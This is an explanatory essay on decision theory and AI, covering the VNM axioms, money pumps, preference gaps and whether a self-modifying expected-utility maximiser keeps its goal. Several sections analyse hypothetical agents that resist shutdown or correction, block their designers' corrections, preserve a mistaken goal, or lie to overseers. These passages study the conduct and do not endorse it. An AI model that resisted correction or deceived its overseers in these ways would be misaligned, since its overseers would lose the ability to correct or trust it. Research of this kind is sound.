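The stronger claim, that capable agents will have simple utility functions about the world, doesn't follow from the VNM theorem. An agent can satisfy the axioms by ranking lotteries by the expected value of any function, so the axioms don't rule out complicated functions or functions about the agent's own actions.

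A machine can be simple without having a simple goal for the world. Physical limits do rule out most policies, because an arbitrary policy needs a separate entry for each history. With two actions and two percepts, there are about 10⁹⁰ histories after 150 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real agent must therefore use a shorter rule, but that rule could be "twitch at random" or "always print the letter A".

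So the claim needs further premises. Bales suggests we might argue for simplicity because simple utility functions are easier to compute with, or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. We might also study what kinds of goal current training methods produce. Bales adds that the more worrying conclusions would probably require a premise about scope as well. A utility function that assigns 1 to every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many, gives an agent reason to survive and acquire resources. Each of these premises needs its own evidence, and we may learn more from that evidence than from the expected-utility model. Bales would still keep the model as one of several.

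In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow instead assumes that an agent's desires are randomly selected. He finds that rational choice is still biased in certain directions, including towards options that leave less to chance. This result applies to real systems only as far as their desires resemble a random draw.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about these premises. *Foom & Doom 2* is pessimistic about technical alignment, but less so than Yudkowsky, and cites consequentialist preferences (preferences about how the world turns out) as one apparent reason for the difference. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah differently, arguing that there is pressure towards goals even if there is no strict entailment.

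### Utility functions with rules and limits

If the axioms allow utility functions about actions, they also allow some that are more useful than the robot's. Let A be a trading program designed only to maximise profit. We can define a second program that gets utility 1 for doing what A would do if A's choice is legal, and for making no trade if A's choice is illegal. It gets 0 for anything else.

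Suppose the best legal trade would earn $3 million and an illegal one would earn $5 million. A makes the illegal trade, and the second program makes no trade. The second program gives up the legal $3 million because of how we wrote its rule, and we could instead have told it to make the most profitable legal trade. Under either rule, it is an expected-utility maximiser in the full sense of the theorem, and it trades exactly as well as A whenever A stays within the law.

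A rule can also refer to the past, for instance "never be the first to cheat a partner". A utility function over the present state can express this rule only if that state includes a record of who cheated first. We need utility over histories to describe an agent that keeps its word, even though it seemed useless for prediction.

A goal can also be limited in scope. A chess engine considers only legal moves, so it never tries to hack its opponent's computer, even though that might win it more games. It still plays far better than any human. An agent that cared only about the quality of the code it was asked to write might be similar. At roughly human levels of ability, it needn't be any worse at its job than an agent with goals about the whole world.

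Rules of this kind are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each lawful step, γ is 0.99, and somebody is about to switch it off. If a single illegal act would keep it running for good, the agent loses 1 now and gains 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 99, so it will break the law to collect the rewards for later lawful steps. The robot and the pit raised the same problem, and the same fix works here, which is to give the agent no reward from its first illegal act onwards.

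Wanting agents with rules and limits is therefore compatible with decision theory, and there are commercial reasons to want them. A company that gives an AI access to its bank account does not want the AI to empty it. Such agents are harder to train, because results are easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One option is to train an unrestricted agent first and then train a second to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. At a rough guess, this would double the cost of training, which is a lot of money but does not show that such agents are impossible to build.

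These arguments get weaker as AI systems become superhuman. An unrestricted agent that is much more capable than its developers might do serious harm before they could train the imitator. A rule such as "don't deceive us" is hard to enforce when overseers can't tell whether the agent is deceiving them, and penalising only the lies they catch may teach it to lie more skilfully. People may also give these systems wider powers as they come to rely on them, and developers in a race may decide that restrictions put them at too great a disadvantage. If an agent with unlimited goals and far more capability than everyone else were then released into a world with weak oversight, it might well win.

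An agent with rules in its utility function is meant to keep them as a person keeps a rule they care about, not as an obstacle they would gladly be rid of. We don't yet know how to check that a trained system does this, or that it would still keep its rules after becoming much more capable. Good behaviour in tests wouldn't be enough, because an agent that treated its rules as obstacles could also pass.

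## Must a capable agent satisfy the axioms?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet the four axioms, but it gives no reason to expect that a real agent, however capable, will meet them. Many writers on AI argue that a sufficiently capable agent would, because an agent that breaks the axioms can lose things it values and get nothing in return, and a sufficiently capable agent wouldn't let that happen.

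Steve Omohundro, whose company was trying to build self-improving AI, gave an early version of this argument in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He conceded that it is hard to show that an AI that developed in a complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms, and thought it more convincing to show that breaking them wastes resources. Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro used the term "vulnerability" for anything that uses up these resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards.

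Omohundro's example was a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution removes such weaknesses only in situations that animals meet, and these had not included shiny bumpers. Omohundro thought a self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses before anything exposed them. Whatever its initial design, it would end up maximising expected utility. The paper behind the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same claim. Yudkowsky argues similarly, and at greater length, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

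### A circle that costs paperclips

The simplest vulnerability is a circle of preferences. Suppose an agent has 100 paperclips and a factory on site A. It prefers site B to site A, site C to site B, and site A to site C, each strongly enough to give up one clip for the move. It also prefers more clips to fewer. A trader offers it three moves:

| Trade | Site | Clips left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
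| One clip to move from A to B | B | 99 |
| One clip to move from B to C | C | 98 |
| One clip to move from C to A | A | 97 |

The agent liked every trade, but it is back on site A with three fewer clips. After 33 rounds it has one clip left. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

Yudkowsky tells the story with pizza toppings and a penny. He calls the agent's strategy dominated because keeping the original slice does strictly better. He then extends the idea from circular preferences to exchange rates. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, a net loss of 3 apples. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges could explain all her trades.

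We can prove a small theorem of this kind. Suppose that for any two sites the agent has a price, the most it would pay to move from one to the other. If the price is negative, the trader must pay the agent. An agent that would pay 2 clips to go from A to B and 3 to go from B to C must demand at least 5 to go from C back to A. Otherwise a trader could profit by moving it from A to B to C and back to A. The theorem is sound, but it assumes the agent has a price for every pair of sites, and so can already compare them all.

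### What the pump assumes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains no trader and no sequence of offers. A money-pump argument needs both, along with several assumptions about the agent.

One assumption behind the money pump is that the agent doesn't simply want to spend a year on each site. If it does, like the traveller in Grace's example who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, its preferences aren't circular. The same was true of the fruit-swapping agent that Bales described. The pump therefore works only if we already know something about what the agent wants.

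A money-pump argument also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same from one trade to the next. The agent that wanted clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday ended up with fewer of both, but it had no single set of preferences by which to count this as a loss. Because the argument tests only whether stable preferences are consistent with each other, it can't show that an agent's preferences will be stable.

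The agent can also avoid the full cycle by looking ahead. If it knows that all three offers are coming, it can work out that moving to C will lead it back to A with 97 clips. It would rather keep B with 99, so it makes one trade and stops.

A cleverer trader can still take a clip from the agent. Say the agent is on site A with 100 clips, and the trader announces the whole schedule of offers in advance. The agent can first give up one clip to end the trading. If it declines, the trader will offer C in exchange for A, without taking a clip, and if it declines that too, B in exchange for A. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept B at the last offer, because it prefers B to A. The offer of C is therefore a choice between C and B, and it would take C. So its first choice is between A with 99 clips and C with 100. It prefers A with 99, so it gives up the clip, even though it could have kept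 site A and all 100 clips by refusing every offer.

So foresight alone does not protect an agent with circular preferences from being money-pumped. The most thorough defence of money-pump arguments is *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book in which the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to justify each axiom of expected utility with a pump. He accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump and tries to answer that objection with better pumps. He claims to have compelling arguments for every axiom except continuity, for which he finds only "almost a money-pump argument".

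In a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the real argument, he points to the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which concerns rules for choosing actions based on observations. Roughly, the theorem states that under certain conditions, a rule that no other rule dominates must maximise expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

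Those conditions matter. Suppose a trader tosses a coin, and an agent can either pass or stake one clip on heads or tails, getting three back if it is right. Neither bet dominates passing, because each loses a clip on one side of the coin. But no probability of heads makes passing the best choice. Betting on heads gains clips on average if the chance of heads is above one third, and betting on tails does so if it is below two thirds, so at least one bet is always better on average than passing. To rule out passing, we have to let the agent choose its bet by tossing a coin of its own, which gains half a clip on average however the trader's coin lands, and assume that it values this gamble at its average gain.

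### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further, arguing that no theorem shows that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Dutch book arguments, which show that certain beliefs lead an agent to accept bets it is sure to lose, constrain only the agent's beliefs. An agent that gives heads a 60% chance and tails a 70% chance would swap one apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, since it values the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It ends up with 0.8 apples either way, which shows that its probabilities should not add up to more than 1, but not that it must be able to compare apples with oranges.

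Thornley mainly challenges the completeness axiom. The agent described earlier has a preferential gap between 100 clips and 100 staples, and an extra clip doesn't make it prefer the clips. Its preferences don't form a cycle, so the three-site pump doesn't work on it, but they are incomplete, so no utility function can represent them. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated the absence of cycles as enough to put every option in a single ranking.

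There is a pump designed for gaps, which Thornley traces to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Call 101 clips A, 100 clips A-minus and 100 staples B. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows what is coming:

1. The trader offers B in exchange for A. If the agent refuses, it keeps A and trading ends.
2. If the agent accepted, the trader offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent ends with A-minus if it accepts this as well, and with B if it refuses.

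The agent has no objection to either trade. If it makes both, it ends up with 100 clips when it could have kept 101.

But the agent can refuse either offer without going against any preference, and refusing one is enough to avoid the loss. In the pump with the sites, by contrast, it wanted each move. Thornley proposes a general policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up 101 clips for the staples won't trade the staples for 100 clips, so it keeps B.

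Thornley shows that this policy never forces the agent to take an option it likes less than another available one, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A, so at least one of them isn't worse than A. Now suppose B is worse than A, so that the policy requires C. C can't be worse than B, because by transitivity it would then also be worse than A, which would make both options worse than A.

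The policy prevents the money pump, but the agent's preferences are still incomplete. If we offered it a choice between 100 staples and 100 clips, with no earlier choices to take into account, it might take either one, even if we added a clip. It therefore still can't be represented as maximising expected utility over clips and staples. To follow the policy, it also has to remember which options it has turned down.

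In practice the difference may be hard to see. On one occasion the agent swaps its clips for staples and then refuses to go back for fewer clips, while on another it keeps the clips. Each time, it behaves roughly as if it had picked one of several utility functions at random and stuck to it.

### Can an agent afford its gaps?

Yudkowsky replied that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent shouldn't object. But Thornley's agent has grounds to object, because it remembers what it gave up.

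The main dispute with Gustafsson is whether the agent may use that memory. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critique of the book, identifies decision-tree separability as an assumption on which the whole chain of arguments relies. This is the assumption that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the part of the decision tree still ahead. Thornley's policy openly violates it, since separability requires an agent holding the staples to treat the offer of 100 clips the same way whether or not it once had 101.

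The assumption is plausible as a standard of rationality, since an agent can't recover an option that is gone. But Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. To predict that capable machines will have complete preferences, we'd have to expect them not to use policies like Thornley's, even though such policies protect them and require little sacrifice. The money-pump arguments against preference gaps give us little reason to expect that. If those arguments fail, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity are weakened too, because they all assume completeness.

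The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different case against gaps in preferences. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose our agent's committee has one member who wants only clips and another who wants only staples. Tomorrow the agent will receive one of two offers, with equal probability: 50 staples for one clip, or 50 clips for one staple. The clip member would veto the first offer and the staple member would veto the second, so the agent would trade nothing. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 24.5 of the item it wants (half of 50, minus half of 1). An agent that can bind itself in advance therefore has a reason to act as though it had an exchange rate between clips and staples.

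This argument is harder to dismiss than the money pump because it needs only missed opportunities, not a trader with bad intentions. But it assumes that each member already values a gamble at its average. The agreement to accept both offers also doesn't settle the exchange rate, which could be anywhere between 50 clips for a staple and 50 staples for a clip.

If the agent plans for very many possible offers, each plan that wastes nothing comes close to using a single exchange rate between clips and staples throughout. But a plan with a rate of two staples per clip brings in more clips and fewer staples than a plan with a rate of one, and the agent may have no preference between the two plans. While it followed its plan, it could act like a maximiser without preferring that plan's utility function to any other.

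In reply to Wentworth, Sami Petersen has tried to show formally how an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies. In the example, the agent would choose among whole plans and rule out any that does worse than another by every member's standard. This would rule out the plan to refuse both offers, but the agent's preferences among the remaining plans could still be incomplete.

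The dispute has practical consequences, because some researchers want to design AI systems to break the axioms. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. They build on Thornley's result that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will then try to cause or prevent that.

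Their solution is to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. This violates continuity, the axiom for which Gustafsson has no full money pump. They also want machines to allow for gaps in human preferences. Someone forced to choose between two answers they can't compare may choose differently on different days, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrational.

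### Independence and sticking to a plan

The arguments for independence involve a chance event between one choice and the next. A weak form of the axiom needs little defence. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the example of a coin toss that decides whether you get a trip to Freedonia or Sylvania. Adding travel money to the Freedonia trip makes the whole prospect better. But the paper finds that the versions of independence strong enough for expected utility theory need notably stronger assumptions.

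Yudkowsky's money-pump argument for independence uses a variant of Allais's choices. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the same as the first, except that a fair coin must land heads before the person gets the chosen option.

Imagine a switch set to A. In a minute, somebody will toss a coin. On heads you get nothing. On tails you get $1 million if the switch is at A, and a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, A is worth a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now A means $1 million for certain, and you pay another penny to move it back. You have spent two cents to leave the switch where it was. (On heads you would have wasted only one.)

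*On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, explains what this pump requires, using a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it is both dynamically consistent and consequentialist. A dynamically consistent agent carries out the plans it makes. Consequentialism here means considering, at each point, only what is still possible. The person at the switch loses money by abandoning a plan, and could avoid the loss by giving up consequentialism instead.

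The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent considers the possibilities before the toss, picks the plan it likes best and follows it. It pays one penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there after tails, even though it would take the certain $1 million if that were the only choice it faced. It violates independence, but the trader does not get a second penny from it.

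Simply predicting your own future choices works less well. Suppose the switch starts at B, and you foresee that after tails you'll move it to A. Since you prefer B before the toss, you would pay a penny to lock the switch. But you could have had B for nothing by leaving the switch alone. The post at first described agents that predict their own choices as immune to money pumps, and now includes a correction prompted by Thornley.

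Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The main argument is that, after tails, the resolute agent either still prefers the certain $1 million and so acts against its own preference, or has come to prefer B and so has changed its preferences instead of defending them. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the agent's preference was always about the whole plan and has not changed.

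*On The Independence Axiom* quotes a related view from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. He says every argument for utility he knows of assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. He thinks an agent need not stop caring about them. An agent that keeps caring would still judge its choice after a coin lands tails as one part of a plan that also covers heads.

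A person might find it hard to turn down a certain million for the sake of a plan made a minute earlier, but a machine could store the plan and execute it. So even if Gustafsson is right that resolute choice is irrational, it doesn't follow that capable machines will avoid it. The prediction that they will satisfy independence is therefore less well supported than the claim that they ought to.

That doesn't mean there is a good reason to violate the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent choosing between two gambles should take more risk if the part they have in common is a large safety net. But in the axiom, a coin flip decides whether the agent gets the common part or the gamble it chose, so ten million euros on heads can't make up for a loss on tails.

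The post also recommends judging bets by how fast they make wealth grow over time. A bet that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances, raises it by 5% on average. But if you repeat the bet, your wealth will typically shrink by about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.9. Refusing this bet is sensible, and an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would refuse it too. The growth-seeking agent departs from expected utility only because its utility function changes when the rules of the gamble change.

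Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the money-pump argument in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking*. They argue that, under very general conditions, a trader can pump any agent that treats unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Many people treat them differently when they bet on red in Ellsberg's urn because they know how many red balls it holds. A resolute agent would presumably avoid this pump as before, by choosing all its bets as a package.

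### A pressure towards coherence

Even if the argument from exploitation fails as a proof, it might still help predict how agents will behave. Grace argues that incoherence gives agents and their makers a reason to change, which makes some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. An agent may notice that it is wasting resources and revise its preferences. Developers may correct the waste or select systems that have less of it. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones.

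Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that limits the owner to evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes.

We could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence of purchases highest, as Shah did for the twitching robot. Grace replies that the assistant's actual motivation is what counts. If it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change. The invented utility function would hide that reason.

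Grace expects an agent that reforms its own preferences to end up with similar ones that conflict less. Suppose an agent is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on treating a red ball as worth twelve blue ones than to develop an unrelated desire. It would then waste less and more effectively pursue what it wants, so she thinks the pressure towards coherence is probably also a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

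This claim is more modest than Omohundro's and more plausible, but it is hard to derive a fixed goal from it. The pressure changes an incoherent agent's preferences, and a price of eleven or fourteen would remove the inconsistency as well as twelve does. Which utility function the agent ends up with depends on how it removes the inconsistency.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. AI Impacts lists what must be true for an agent to reform itself without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if its preferences are not written down anywhere. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, rather than concluding that the loss was fine because every trade was good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. AI Impacts allows that the pressure may often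 be too weak to matter. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, as Grace notes, and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions. An AI that could inspect and edit its own code might become coherent much faster.

An agent that is already coherent is under no such internal pressure, however odd its goal. Grace imagines one that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, so it has nothing to repair. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 on a Tuesday, the owner has good reason to change the agent's goal.

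## Would an expected-utility maximiser keep its goal if it could rewrite itself?

An agent with coherent preferences that can edit its own code could still replace its goal with another, perhaps one that is easier to achieve. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007; conference volume 2008) contains the best-known argument that it wouldn't.

An agent deciding whether to change its goal has to use its current goal to compare the future in which it changes with the future in which it doesn't. Suppose a paperclip agent could turn itself into a staple agent. It expects to make 10 million clips if it stays as it is, and 10 million staples and no clips if it changes. The staple agent would be pleased with the second outcome, but the paperclip agent is making the choice and judges both outcomes by the number of clips, so it keeps its goal.

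Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a malicious arsonist who gives a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against its original goal for the rest of its existence. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

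He calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that an agent will act on unless something counteracts it, and he names several exceptions.

### Hibbard's proof

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* turned the argument into a short proof. In his version, a policy returns the next action and the policy to use afterwards for each history. The agent values a policy by its present utility function u, whichever policies come later. At every history, it picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

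The agent never has a reason to switch policies, because its own policy already picks the best available action and successor after every observation. For switching to be strictly better at some point, the new policy would have to do strictly better after at least one observation, which is impossible.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to rewrite itself for no gain.

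Everitt and colleagues object that the proof establishes too little. It shows that the agent never rewrites itself under one of its best policies, but it may do so under other policies that it rates equally good. The proof even holds for an agent that does not know what self-modification would do to it.

### Three ways to value the future

An agent that selects its next utility function with each action, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, needs a rule for valuing futures in which that function is different. They compare three kinds of agent:

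| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to choose its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have at each step | Either its present policy or its future one |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Its present one | Whichever policy it will actually have |

Suppose a paperclip agent has a discount factor of 0.9, and its factory produces 0.6 utility per step by its present utility function. Running the factory this way forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent could instead replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, but it would then have no reason to run the factory well. Suppose output then falls to 0.1 per step, as measured by the original function, and that we count from the first step after the change.

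| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent gives the rewritten future a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent scores that future with its present function but wrongly expects to keep running the factory as before, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent foresees the fall in output and values the rewritten future at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. It would accept a new utility function only if output stayed at 0.6 a step or higher.

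### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove one theorem about each agent. Theorem 14 shows that a hedonistic agent can't do better than to set its utility function to a constant 1. No plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and a plan that installs the constant function and keeps it reaches this limit, whatever the agent does in the world.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers want it to find good moves, but a bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1. A hedonistic agent uses the command and then has no reason to play chess well. At worst, its only remaining aim is to survive so that it keeps getting a perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off. They leave open which would happen.

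The theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will affect its later actions, because the agent scores those actions with the constant function too.

Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent assigns equal value to two policies that differ only in a single self-modification. In the model, neither percepts nor utilities depend on the modification, and the agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, so the modification doesn't affect its calculation. An ignorant agent may therefore wreck its own circuits without preferring to. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they treat it as separate from the world it acts on.

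Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy is optimal. Even if the agent later changes its policy, every action it takes will be as good, by the original utility function, as the one its initial policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is choosing its next policy. It gives every possible next percept a nonzero probability, so adopting a policy that would act suboptimally after even one of them has a lower expected value than keeping the initial policy. An agent that acts optimally won't adopt such a policy. Its next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same reasoning applies to each later step.

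Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, since a realistic agent by definition maximises expected utility as measured by its original utility function. They improve on Hibbard by showing that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, however it breaks ties. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for situations that will never arise.

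The theorem doesn't prove that the utility function stays the same. A realistic agent may replace it with any other function that leads to equally good actions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes this drift in a related model and rules it out by having the agent choose, among equally good actions, one that leaves the reward function unchanged.

The new utility function could differ drastically from the old one. A paperclip agent that had worked out its best policy could adopt a function that assigns 1 to following that policy and 0 to anything else, as in the recipe that fits a utility function to any behaviour. It would make as many paperclips as before, but its utility function would no longer refer to them. Under Theorem 16, this change is harmless, but the agent would have lost its goal by the strict definition of a fixed goal, which requires the formula to stay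 the same.

### What the proof requires

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three conditions for an agent to keep its goal and notes that common learning methods violate some of them. The agent must predict future scenarios and judge them by its present utility function. Model-free agents don't do this, because they learn from experience which actions bring reward without predicting the actions' effects. The agent must also predict how a modification would affect its later policy. Q-learning, a standard training method, doesn't meet this condition, because it values each action as if the agent would then take the actions it currently rates highest, whatever it will actually do. The utility function must also not favour modifications itself, and a learned one might.

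As *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) points out, the mathematics also assumes that the agent is a perfect maximiser with perfect knowledge of its environment, which no real agent is. It further assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should let the agent learn this instead.

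Theorem 16 requires utility to be bounded and discounted. This guarantees that a best policy exists, since the distant future can hardly affect the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utility of at most 1 per step, everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the paperclip maximiser as LessWrong defines it. Omohundro's informal argument still applies, as long as the agent can compare its options.

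Finally, the utility of a history and the probability of the next percept must not depend on which modifications the agent has made. One of Omohundro's exceptions breaks the condition on utility. He imagines an agent whose utility is the total time that its stored utility function equals zero. The agent's best move is to overwrite that function with zero. He calls this a very obscure case and doubts anyone would want to build such a system.

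He also mentions an agent that deletes parts of its bulky utility function that it doesn't expect to use, because it needs the storage. This falls outside the theorem for a different reason. A perfect maximiser would gain nothing from the spare memory.

Everitt and colleagues could have avoided the problem by penalising the agent for any self-modification. They preferred not to, because some rewrites are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's calculations, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spares only those. Omohundro thinks a penalty wouldn't work anyway, because an agent with a revulsion to editing its own code might build a second agent to run the improved code for it.

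The theorem also doesn't rule out some threats to the designers' intentions. For example, the chess agent could still tamper with its percepts by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

### Protecting the wrong goal

A realistic agent protects its current utility function, even if its designers made a mistake in it. Suppose the designers of the agent with the factory had meant to ask for staples and now want to correct the error. After the correction the factory would make no clips, so the value of the future according to the agent's current utility function would fall from 6 to 0.

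The agent would sacrifice a lot to prevent this. If it could block the correction by closing the factory for five steps, its future would still be worth 6 × 0.9⁵, or about 3.5. It would accept a closure of any finite length, because it values even a long-delayed return to making clips more than no return.

Theorem 16 doesn't cover correction by people, because nobody in the model can edit the agent from outside. But Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist correction for the same reason it wouldn't edit itself. An agent that keeps its goal and also lets people correct it needs something more than the realistic way of valuing the future.

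Exploration raises a similar problem. Designers often make a learning agent occasionally try unfamiliar actions so that it doesn't get stuck with false beliefs about the world. The agent usually estimates that these actions will lower its expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop trying them and never discover that its estimate was wrong.

### Learning a goal and changing it

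Designers who don't know exactly what goal to give an agent might want it to learn the goal as it runs. Whether a realistic agent will cooperate depends on how they set up the learning.

Suppose an agent will make 10 clips or 10 staples tomorrow. Its designers want one or the other, each with probability 0.5, and the agent can ask them today. Under one design, its utility is the number of items it makes of the kind the designers want. If it makes clips without asking, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it asks first, it can be sure of 10, so it would give up almost 5 items to get the answer.

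Under another design, the agent's utility function counts clips today, and the designers' answer will replace that function tomorrow. If the answer arrives, the agent will switch to staples half the time, so by today's function that future is worth 5 clips on average. Blocking the answer is worth 10, so the agent blocks it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

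The agent that asks has a fixed goal and is uncertain about a fact, namely what its designers want. Its estimate of a clip's utility may change completely, but the rule that produces the estimate stays the same. Hibbard describes a general scheme of this type, which he credits to Daniel Dewey. The agent gives each candidate utility function a probability based on what it has observed, and so learns which ones to weight most heavily.

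Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, make the same point with a mathematical example. An agent might want one thing if a certain conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, it starts to behave differently without needing to edit its utility function.

None of this makes the agent correctable in general. If the designers get the learning rule wrong, so that the agent misreads their answers, the agent has the same reason to protect that rule as a paperclip maximiser has to protect its goal.

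### Changing a goal to influence others

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal better by adopting a different one that others can see. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows this to possible attackers. If they believe it, they leave the agent alone.

Miller and colleagues develop this idea and give three conditions that they think will hold in most such cases: the agent expects that changing its utility function will lead to better outcomes by the standard of the old one, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

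In one of their games, Alice can be nice or mean to the agent. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if Alice is nice, a paperclip agent gets 10 million clips, or 8 million if it then gives her a reward. If she is mean, it gets 3 million. The agent promises the reward, but once Alice has been nice, giving the reward would lose it 2 million clips and gain it nothing, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and is mean, which leaves the agent with 3 million clips.

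Now suppose the agent visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 million clips. It will then hand over the reward, Alice knows this, and the agent ends up with 8 million clips instead of 3 million. The agent judged the change by the goal it had at the time, as Omohundro said it would, and approved it because it led to more clips. Theorem 16 doesn't apply because Alice's behaviour is a percept that depends on the modification.

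Miller and colleagues describe several other gains of this kind. In one, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one of them visibly makes itself hate receiving less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. If both do it, neither gets anything. In another example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

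Honesty can also be a disadvantage, though. For example, an agent might defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers who know it is strong leave it alone, and those who know it is weak destroy it. If they can't tell, they only raid the fields. An agent that can't lie will announce when its castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If everybody knows the agent can lie, it suffers a raid every time but never loses the castle, which may well be better.

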